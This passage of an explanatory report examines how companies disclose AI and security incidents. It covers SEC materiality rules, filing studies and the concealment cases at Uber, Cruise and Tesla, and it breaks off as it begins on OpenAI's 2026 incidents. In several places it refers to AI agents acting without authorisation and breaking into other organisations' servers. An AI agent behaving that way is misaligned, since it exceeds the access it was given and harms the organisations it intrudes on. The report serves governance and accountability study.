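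*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger figure, an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% across five US banks and financial firms. If that were typical, an AI incident would be among the worst things that could happen to a bank, and banks would be strongly tempted to hide one.

Five firms are too few to support such a conclusion, because one of them can account for most of the average. If four lost 5% each and the fifth lost 85.2%, the average would be exactly −21.04%. The usual 95% confidence interval for those invented figures runs from a loss of about 66% to a gain of about 23%, which is consistent with incidents having no effect. A firm that lost that much might also have been failing for other reasons. Durongkadej and colleagues found that firms with AI incidents had higher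 bankruptcy risk and lower operating cash flow than firms without them, which could mean that incidents weaken firms or that weak firms have more incidents. They estimated a far smaller three-day loss, 0.13%, for the rest of the financial industry.

Research on cyberattacks is older and more extensive than research on AI incidents, but it still has statistical problems. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024), an event study of cyber incidents at listed firms, found a price effect that was significant at the 1% level with ordinary standard errors. With corrected standard errors, the result contradicted most earlier event studies. The particularly damaging incidents were mainly data breaches and attacks on health companies.

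Operational losses, which come from things such as fraud and system failures, are another place to look for a cost besides share prices. McLemore, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, examined these losses at bank holding companies. Banks that invested more in AI lost more per dollar of assets, especially if their risk management was weak. Some of the losses came from small, frequent incidents, which are unlikely to move a share price or reach a newspaper.

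### Incidents that nobody reported

An event study needs a date on which the public learned of the event, so it cannot include an incident that stayed secret. If companies admit minor incidents and hide serious ones, the average loss in a sample of known incidents will be lower than the true average. Researchers can also miss incidents that have been officially published. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) reports 20 trading errors by AI-driven systems that were described on financial regulators' websites but did not appear in any of four prominent AI incident databases.

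*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyberattacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month outsiders discovered a withheld attack, and by about 0.7% for a disclosed one.

If the two groups of attacks were equally serious, the additional 2.9 percentage points are the penalty for concealment (*R* in the inequality). Leaving fines aside, a company would gain from silence only if the chance of discovery was below 0.7/3.6, or about 19%. But if the withheld attacks were more serious and would have cost 3.6% even if disclosed, there was no penalty for concealment, and a company gained from silence unless discovery was certain. Amir, Levi and Livne thought their results were consistent with managers withholding the more severe attacks. They estimated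 that managers disclosed an attack once investors already thought it about 40% likely.

This is stronger evidence of self-protection than anything in the AI studies, because it includes attacks that companies had not announced. It leaves out attacks that nobody discovered. Some companies may also have withheld nothing, because they learned of an attack only when outsiders did.

Share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk, according to Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), as cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance, or the companies that disclose risks may be larger and more diversified, so that any incident matters less to them. If disclosure itself dampens the reaction, companies have a financial reason to be open about risks, though a vague warning may bring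 much of the same benefit.

### What a listed company has to report

US securities law does not require companies to report every incident. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. It added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A 10% chance of a $2 billion fine is an expected loss of $200 million, which is 1% of the value of a $20 billion company and 0.005% of the value of a $4 trillion one. An incident that is material for a small developer can therefore be immaterial for a much larger one.

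The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets, requires listed US companies to file an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and, when certain events occur, a current report (Form 8-K). Its Item 105 requires companies to describe the material factors that make an investment in them risky. These risk factors describe what could go wrong, so companies need not list past problems there, and the rule discourages including risks that could apply to any company. A company that wants to go public must also include risk factors in its filing, as Anthropic must in its own.

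The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk in their securities filings rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to a count by the Conference Board, a business research group, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues. The National Law Review reported that reputational damage was the most common AI risk, named by 38% of the companies.

The SEC adopted a stricter rule for cyberattacks in 2023. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K gives a company four business days to report a material cybersecurity incident. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, and it must decide without unreasonable delay after discovery. A slow investigation can therefore delay the report without using up any of the four days.

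This rule also covers the victim of a rogue agent more clearly than the developer. An event counts as an incident only if it endangers the company's own information systems or the information in them. Suppose an agent developed by one listed company breaks into another's server. The victim would have to report the break-in if it was material to its investors, but the developer could argue that its own systems were never in danger.

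### Following 307 incidents into the filings

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, examined how often incidents reported in the press could be found in the companies' later filings. They used the 27 July 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media reports. It held 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 onwards, and they could connect 307 of these to 21 listed US companies. The rest involved private, foreign or delisted companies, organisations they could not confidently identify, or no particular organisation. Alphabet accounted for 86 of the 307, Meta for 81, Tesla for 36 and Microsoft for 35.

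For each incident, researchers searched the company's 8-K, 10-K and 10-Q forms from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific passage they found.

| Most specific passage in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence of it | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
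| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

General warnings were common, but many had little to do with the incident. Only 84 of the 278 matched both the incident's technology and its harm. A privacy warning, for example, would count as related to a chatbot's data leak even if the passage never mentioned chatbots.

The seven incidents in the top two rows involved four companies: three involved General Motors, two Meta, one Tesla and one Zillow, a property website. Each had affected the company's accounts or become a legal matter. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that bought and sold homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported a restructuring cost of $478 million at Cruise, its driverless-car company. Companies made no specific disclosure about any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, or any of the 57 errors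 by generative AI, which produces text and images.

Keyword searches can miss disclosures, so Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings in full for 40 incidents that seemed to lack specific disclosure, and found none that the search had missed. With a sample of 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7.2%, which would add about 20 incidents to the seven, but specific disclosure would still be rare. The split between the top two rows is less reliable, because a second coder disagreed about all three incidents that the first had placed in the legal row.

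Companies disclosed two of 42 severe incidents, one of 50 moderate ones and four of 215 limited ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, and seven disclosures are too few to tell whether companies were more open about serious incidents. The test could reliably detect a difference only if the disclosure rate for severe incidents were about seven times the rate for limited ones.

### Matching 1,901 incidents by the kind of risk

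In the risk factors of their securities filings, companies can warn of the kind of incident that later happens. Allmendinger and colleagues looked for such warnings in 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They also combined the AI Incident Database with two other public collections to get 9,001 incidents. They sorted both the warnings and the incidents into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a published classification of AI risks.

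Of the 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company that had filed an annual report before the incident and another periodic report after it. In 845 cases (44.5%), the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand and still did so afterwards. In 99 cases (5.2%), it disclosed the risk type only afterwards. In 950 cases (50.0%), it did not disclose the risk type before or after the incident. In the remaining seven, the company had warned of the risk type beforehand but dropped the warning from its next report.

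In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had warned about in its securities filings. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings contained no warning about that type of harm.

Filings disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which a system makes errors, breaks down or is attacked. The figure was only 2% for what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news, and the concentration of power. The disclosure rate for representational harms, such as discriminatory or toxic output about a group of people, moved from one extreme to the other.

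| Kind of harm | Risk type undisclosed, earlier incidents | Risk type undisclosed, incidents since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–2019) | 19% |
| Representational harms | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

Across all kinds of harm, the undisclosed share of incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The share fell because incidents of a disclosed type became more common, rising from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026. The number of undisclosed incidents hardly changed, at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter.

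Companies rarely added these warnings because of their own mistakes. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases in which a company began to disclose a type of risk. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Almost all of the new disclosures (94%) date from 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, so lawyers at many companies seem to have added AI to their lists of risks at about the same time. Cybersecurity warnings had followed a similar pattern. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies disclosed cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

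Companies whose securities filings already contained a warning usually added nothing about the risk after an incident. In the 845 cases with warnings before and after, 45% of companies left the passage unchanged and 44% altered it without adding anything about the risk. About 4% named the technology, product or harm involved, or reported the incident itself. Across all 1,901 incidents, companies reported 33 themselves, or 1.7%. Chincholikar and Chawla found a similar rate of 1.3%, but the two studies share a database and many of the same companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate samples.

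### How far to trust the matching

Allmendinger and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to label the incidents and passages, and had a smaller Claude model label a sample as a check. Two models from one developer may make the same mistakes, so the comparison with a human coder is stronger evidence that the labels are accurate. Agreement between the human and the main model was 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 filing passages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

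The matching favors companies because it accepts loosely related warnings. Two models reread 94 of the incidents with warnings before and after, and each judged that the warning described the harm in 89 cases. But the main model classed nearly half of the 94 warnings as general statements about the company's AI or about another system. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about a Bing chatbot that made things up. A stricter test would leave more than half of the incidents without a proper warning.

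The 2% figure for social system harms depends more on the categories. With seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, filings covered about 42% of these harms, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as a warning about damage to the news. Allmendinger and colleagues have good reason to keep the two apart, since a wrong answer to one customer differs from the collapse of a newspaper's readership. Even with the broad categories, social system harms went undisclosed much more often than system failures (58% against 33%), so the choice of categories explains only part of the gap.

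Both studies leave out the companies at the centre of the summer's events. OpenAI does not file with the SEC, but the databases link it to more incidents than any SEC filer except Alphabet. Anthropic also ranks high. The results describe Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft much better than they describe a frontier developer that sells little except AI.

### Concealment or a correct reading of materiality?

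The 300 incidents without specific disclosure and the 950 without even a general warning were already public, because both samples came from public records, mostly news reports. Leaving a well-known event out of a 10-K does not hide it from an investor who reads the news, so these are not counts of cover-ups. Incidents that companies have kept entirely to themselves are more worrying, but neither study can show how many there are.

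The omissions also look more like judgments about what is financially material than attempts at concealment. Chincholikar and Chawla found large costs and legal trouble among the incidents that companies disclosed, whereas a company trying to hide its most expensive problems would have left out events such as Zillow's $304 million loss. Part of this finding follows from how they defined their categories, one of which consists of legal consequences, but the Zillow and General Motors losses do not depend on that category. Allmendinger and colleagues found the same tendency in the warnings. Companies increasingly warn investors about discrimination and loss of privacy, because the people affected can complain, sue or leave. The filings hardly mention disinformation, which harms the public at large and so rarely gives one person a claim against the company.

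Neither study measured what the omitted incidents cost, so neither shows that they were cheap. The materiality rule also leaves a lot to each company's judgment. Microsoft warned investors about biased data in 2018. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72, even though some of those incidents injured workers or failed users. These incidents may have been trivial for two such large businesses. But companies of similar size reached quite different conclusions about what investors would want to know, so it is hard to tell whether a company omitted a warning because the risk was immaterial or because omitting it was convenient.

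Most of the omissions are probably legal, but they leave the public badly informed. A company can apply the materiality test in good faith and never mention a harm that costs it nothing. Fines can turn such a harm into a financial risk. Another option is to require companies to report their effects on people as well as on investors. Allmendinger and colleagues favour this approach, known as double materiality.

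### Risks called hypothetical after they had happened

Securities law is stricter when a company chooses to make a public statement. Allmendinger and colleagues cite three SEC cases in which companies described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened.

Yahoo learned in late 2014 that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts. For nearly two years it disclosed only the risk of a breach in its filings. It announced the theft in September 2016, after agreeing to sell its main business to Verizon, which then cut the price by $350 million. In 2018 Yahoo's successor, Altaba, paid $35 million to settle the SEC's charges. The fine was a tenth of the price cut and came much later, so it would have done little to deter a manager who expected to complete the sale before anyone found out.

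Facebook discovered in 2015 that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. For more than two years, it told investors that such misuse might occur. In 2019 it agreed to pay $100 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Pearson, an education publisher, described a data breach as a hypothetical risk in a 2019 report, after hackers had stolen millions of student records. It paid $1 million to settle SEC charges in 2021. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the charges, so no court tested the SEC's evidence.

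According to the SEC, each company knew about the event when it issued its misleading statement. The filing studies do not show whether companies had such knowledge. If a company warns that its agents "may" act without authorisation, an investigator needs to know whether anyone at the company already knew that one had done so. Even that knowledge may not establish a motive, because the person drafting the risk factors may have copied last year's text without asking the security team. The SEC noted in the Yahoo case that it does not second-guess good-faith judgments about disclosing cyber incidents, but it did not consider leaving hundreds of millions of stolen accounts out of the filings for two years to be such a judgment.

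Companies need only a few words to acknowledge that a risk has already materialised. Tesla told investors in 2021 that its cars "have been involved and we expect in the future will be involved" in fatal accidents. That sentence gives no details of any crash, but it does not present crashes as only a possibility. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Meta added AI agents to its warnings after an incident without acknowledging that the risk had materialised.

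The courts have been less clear than the SEC. In 2023 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, allowed investors to sue Facebook over risk warnings it had phrased as hypothetical. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question, and other appeals courts take a narrower view of when investors can sue over such warnings. In a separate case that year, *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, even if SEC rules required the information, though they can still sue over a half-truth. The ruling may give companies a reason to say nothing about a risk rather than describe it badly, although the SEC can still act against the omission.

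### A proposal for AI incident reports

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the cyber rule's approach to AI, with a dedicated Form 8-K item for AI incidents, a permanent section on AI in the 10-K, and guidance on what counts as material. It also proposes reversing parts of the JOBS Act, a 2012 law that made it easier for large private companies to avoid public reporting. That law raised the threshold at which a company must report from 500 registered shareholders to 2,000, provided that fewer than 500 of them are ordinary investors without large incomes or assets.

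The change for private companies might matter most, because a new item on Form 8-K would not cover developers that don't file the form. The new item would also keep the materiality test, so a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could reasonably decide that one break-in at a statistics portal was immaterial, even if break-ins at more than 100 organisations were material together. Any report would go to investors, but Services Australia needed to be told directly which portal to fix.

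A US mining rule suggests that reports to investors can also protect other people. Since 2010, mining companies have had to report certain safety orders on Form 8-K, whether or not they are material, and to include their safety records in their periodic reports. These records were already public elsewhere. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners were subject to the rule with mines whose owners were not, and found that it reduced injuries by about 13%. Managers seem to have paid more attention to the records once they appeared in reports to shareholders. A similar rule for AI would be harder to write, because government inspectors already record mine accidents and no one does the same for rogue agents.

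The SEC has declined to adopt special disclosure rules for AI and relies on the general materiality test, a position its chairman, Paul Atkins, set out in December 2025. Under that test, Alphabet and Meta decide whether an incident is important enough to tell investors about, subject to later challenge by the SEC or in court. Private developers do not have to make that decision for a public filing.

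## What investigators and courts found at Uber, Cruise and Tesla

Securities filings rarely show what a company knew when it kept quiet. Someone has to read its internal messages or question its staff under oath to find out. Outsiders did this at Uber and, to a lesser extent, at Tesla. At Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, a law firm with full access to internal records published its findings.

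### Uber

After the breach, Uber's managers had to decide whether to tell an authority about something it could not easily discover itself. An AI developer faces the same decision after an incident, so the case is comparable even though the breach had nothing to do with AI. The evidence is unusually strong because a jury heard it and an appeals court reviewed it.

In 2014 a hacker found a login key in publicly visible code on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, and used it to download data on tens of thousands of Uber drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began investigating Uber's data security. In 2015 Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer. He gave FTC staff a presentation on Uber's security and testified about the company's use of encryption.

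In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's systems by almost the same route and took the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. They also took the personal details of 57 million customers, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (2025).

Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), Sullivan and colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the break-in as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, and did not mention that the hackers had downloaded data. Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the breach had shown that some of it was unencrypted. He and his team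 knew that news of the breach would "play very badly based on previous assertions".

The hack stayed secret for more than a year. In autumn 2017 Sullivan told Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about it but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. The FTC withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared a new one that required Uber to report more.

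A jury convicted Sullivan on 5 October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, or concealing a felony. On 4 May 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today (2025). The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction on 13 March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his last possible appeal on 29 June 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

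Sullivan argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit rejected this because permission must exist at the time of access. It added that allowing retroactive permission could encourage extortion, since hackers could steal data and then demand that permission as part of the ransom.

The decision would not cover every AI developer that keeps quiet. The obstruction charge required a pending federal proceeding that Sullivan knew about. Uber accepted that it had a duty to disclose the breach to the FTC, and the court did not decide whether Sullivan could have been guilty of obstruction simply for withholding information he had no duty to disclose. The misprision charge required a completed felony, here intentional access to a computer without authorisation. It is doubtful whether an AI agent's break-in would count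 if no person intended it.

Sullivan's motive is clearer than most. He was protecting his own reputation as well as Uber's value, because he had personally vouched for the company's security. Khosrowshahi had not, which may have made it easier for him to disclose the breach.

### Cruise: the accident and the first morning

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath it. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles an hour.

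Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise's staff had known and what they had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024 in a filing to a state regulator (Cruise, 2024).

The first news stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise already had a 14-second video showing the Nissan hitting the woman first, and its senior managers concentrated on correcting the story. Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco, and its vice-president of global government affairs wrote that the company was "under siege". Cruise's first public statement, at 12:53 a.m., did not mention the dragging because its writers did not yet know about it.

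At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director who had studied the car's data posted a message in a channel with 77 employees, saying that the car had moved after the collision, apparently with the woman underneath. By the time Cruise began briefing officials that morning, more than 100 employees had been told, including some who gave the briefings.

Senior managers discussed the dragging at a 6:45 a.m. meeting and decided not to change the public statement. Afterwards an employee described them as leaning towards "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". For the rest of the day, press staff told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, and CNBC and ABC News published versions of this claim. When a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging on 5 October, Cruise chose not to respond. Forbes broke the story the next day, and Cruise did not remove the false sentence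 from its press notes until 13 October.

### What each regulator was told

Cruise gave some officials much more information than it gave others. The table draws on Quinn Emanuel's findings, a later statement by federal prosecutors and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

| Audience | What Cruise said about the dragging on 3 October | What video it showed or sent |
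|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Nothing | Full video, with connection problems |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | Nothing in the meeting or in that day's written report | The dragging did not play in the meeting; Cruise sent the full video later that day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | Nothing | Disputed: Cruise staff said they played the full video, but the DMV said it saw only part |
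| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi services | That the car stopped immediately on impact | None until 19 October; Cruise staff said the CPUC had declined an offer to see it |
| City police, fire and transport departments | A full discussion, according to Cruise staff | Full video, without connection problems |
| Reporters | That the car stopped immediately on impact | A clip that ended before the dragging |

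Notes from a Cruise planning session for the NHTSA meeting record a deputy general counsel's view that the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case the regulators asked about it. They also chose the full video over a shorter one because they did not want anyone to accuse them of "hiding the ball". But the presenter's home internet connection kept interrupting the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

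In the first account the CPUC received, a Cruise employee told one of its analysts by telephone that the car had stopped immediately and contacted Cruise's remote assistance staff. Cruise was telling reporters much the same thing, although the CPUC's ruling does not explain why the employee said it. The CPUC asked for video on 5 October and received it two weeks later. On 24 October Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with the CPUC and other regulators, which the CPUC's ruling called misleading.

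On the same day, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars in California. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. In its technical review, Quinn Emanuel could not determine which video Cruise had shown the DMV.

### Cruise's decision to keep driving

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until they could better detect a person underneath them. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the evidence did not justify doing so, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

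The decision was not obviously unreasonable, since this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles of driving. But Cruise knew by then that the car had misread a serious collision and made the situation worse, and another car with the same software might have done the same.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise on 16 October, after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians, according to its *PE23018 Close Resume*. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October and later recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software. In its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, Cruise described the pause as proactive, but it came two days after California had suspended the company's permit.

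### Did Cruise intend to mislead its regulators?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees intentionally misled regulators or hid the details. The firm found that they had meant to disclose the dragging by playing the full video and waiting for questions. It blamed their failure on poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a fundamental misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to the government and the public.

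This conclusion deserves some caution because Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reports that the CPUC relied on the firm's report and declined a request from San Francisco's transport agency for an independent inquiry. Still, the firm's report does not read like a whitewash, because it contains much that embarrasses Cruise, including the messages about the press.

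Some of the evidence supports the firm's conclusion. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and also showed it to the police, which it is unlikely to have done if it had planned to hide the dragging. The connection problems explain why some officials missed the dragging during the meetings, but not why Cruise left it out of its written report to NHTSA that afternoon, which had to describe what happened after the crash, or why it did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the accident.

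In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, an admission that went further than Quinn Emanuel's findings (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Under a deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise had to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year. Prosecutors could bring the case to trial if Cruise broke the terms within three years.

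The admission and the law firm's conclusion only partly contradict each other. Quinn Emanuel was assessing Cruise's dealings with several regulators, while the criminal charge concerned a written report to one of them. Companies also have reasons to settle besides guilt, and no jury tested the evidence. But it would be wrong to cite the firm's finding of bad judgement without the later admission.

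The CPUC did not have to decide whether the company meant to mislead it, because its rules allow it to penalise companies that do so by leaving out essential facts, even unintentionally. This makes the rule easier to enforce, but a penalty under it is weaker evidence of the company's motives.

The clearest evidence that Cruise was protecting itself is how it dealt with the press. To avoid another round of news coverage, its head of communications advised against giving reporters the full details, and said the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Cruise had no legal duty to brief reporters, but its staff kept giving them a statement that senior communications staff knew was false. The public had an interest in the truth, since people in San Francisco were still sharing the streets with these cars.

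### The fines and General Motors' investment

Cruise's penalties were small.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1,500,000 |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 |
| Total | | $2,112,500 |

The CPUC fined Cruise the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, according to a ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission (2024). The NHTSA figure comes from *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Cruise also paid the injured woman an $8 million settlement (SFist), nearly four times the total of the three penalties.

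General Motors had far more at stake. In 2024 it decided to put another $850 million into Cruise, according to a headline in EVMagz, and the three penalties together came to about 0.25% of that sum. They were about 0.02% of its total spending on Cruise since 2016, which exceeded $10 billion. A charge of $7,500 a day is too small to deter a company of this size from giving late notice, though a larger daily charge could.

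Cruise lost much more from the permit suspension than from the fine, because it could no longer run its driverless taxis in California. Carscoops reported that nine senior figures left, including Vogt, and that the company cut 24% of its workforce. The restructuring cost General Motors $478 million. In the reporting inequality, the fine (*F*) was negligible, but the extra loss from withholding information (*R*) may have been very large. *R* can't be calculated exactly, because the accident might have led to a suspension even if Cruise had been completely open about it.

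In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless-taxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. The accident and its aftermath had set Cruise back a year against its competitors, so they probably contributed to the decision, but a driverless-taxi company can also fail for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Tesla

The Tesla case began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

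Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Part of the dispute was about data the car had recorded around the time of the crash, which Tesla said it did not have. An expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's own computer, and Tesla acknowledged that there had been a copy on its servers. The plaintiffs accused the company of withholding evidence, while Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

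A large company can lose track of a file, and denying that it has data the other side might recover from the wreck would be risky. But Tesla also had an obvious financial reason not to search very hard. In Tesla's case, unlike Uber's and Cruise's, no published internal messages show what staff were thinking.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict did not establish that Tesla had deliberately hidden the data.

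Tesla's honesty came up at the trial, mainly over its marketing. According to *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, a news report republished by Value the Markets, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" itself showed Tesla was willing to mislead people. Tesla later objected that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about the system. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, rejected Tesla's arguments and upheld the verdict in February 2026.

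Tesla maintains that the driver caused the crash and that its car had no defect, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. McGee had taken his eyes off the road, and the jury evidently assigned most of the responsibility to someone other than Tesla. The company also said that Florida law limited the punitive damages to roughly $23 million, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. That would reduce the total to about $66 million, slightly more than the $60 million settlement Tesla had rejected before the trial.

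The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked it to overturn the verdict. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked it to do the same, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would leave Tesla owing about $170 million. The appeal was still pending on 9 July, the date of the latest update to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), and no decision had been reported by early October.

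### The three cases compared

Self-protection influenced what people at Uber and Cruise disclosed, but they were protecting more than the share price. Sullivan was also defending his own statements to the FTC, and Cruise's managers were preoccupied with headlines that wrongly reported who had hit the woman first. Someone who feels unfairly accused may easily justify leaving out the part for which the company is responsible. Tesla had a financial motive, but there is too little evidence to establish whether the company acted on that motive.

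The companies also gave false or incomplete accounts rather than simply refusing to speak. Uber disguised the payment to the hackers as a routine reward for reporting a security flaw. Cruise described the first half of the accident accurately and left out the second. Tesla denied having data that it had. An overseer can easily miss this kind of behaviour because it has received an answer and may see no reason to keep asking.

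In all three cases, the truth came out because someone else had access to the evidence. Uber's new chief executive had access to the company's records, and the Tesla plaintiffs had the computer from the wrecked car. Cruise's video had gone to several public bodies, so one could tell another what it had seen. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's server, that organisation's logs may also reveal what happened, if they record enough detail and someone thinks to check them.

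Sullivan was criminally convicted for the concealment itself. Cruise paid small fines for concealment and lost much more when it could not operate. Tesla faces the largest award of the three, $243 million, but for its part in the crash, so that amount does not measure the penalty for withholding data.

These three cases cannot show how often companies conceal incidents. Court decisions rarely cover companies that reported promptly, and they never cover those whose concealment went undiscovered. Suppose that 100 companies each have an incident. The public would learn of three concealments if 10 companies concealed their incidents and outsiders discovered 30% of those, or if 60 companies did and outsiders discovered 5%.

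Selection also affects what the known cases look like. Concealment is more likely to fail if many people know about it, if it leaves a written trail or if someone outside the company has a copy of the evidence. All three applied at Cruise, where more than 100 employees were informed, there were thousands of messages and the police had a video. Cases that stay hidden may involve fewer people and records, so they may look more deliberate, or just luckier, than those investigators have studied.

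## How OpenAI handled its 2026 incidents

There is less evidence about OpenAI than about Uber or Cruise, because nobody has yet published the company's internal messages. The Federal Trade Commission and a US senator have opened inquiries that may make some of them public. For now, the evidence is mainly OpenAI's own reports, its testimony in Sydney and documents from the Australian government. These are enough to compare its behaviour across several incidents, which is better evidence of its motives than any single delay.

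### The 2023 intrusion

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. Executives told employees that April, but did not tell the public or law enforcement. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in 2024. Its anonymous sources said the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI's 2023 Breach Raises Questions About AI Industry Transparency* (2024).

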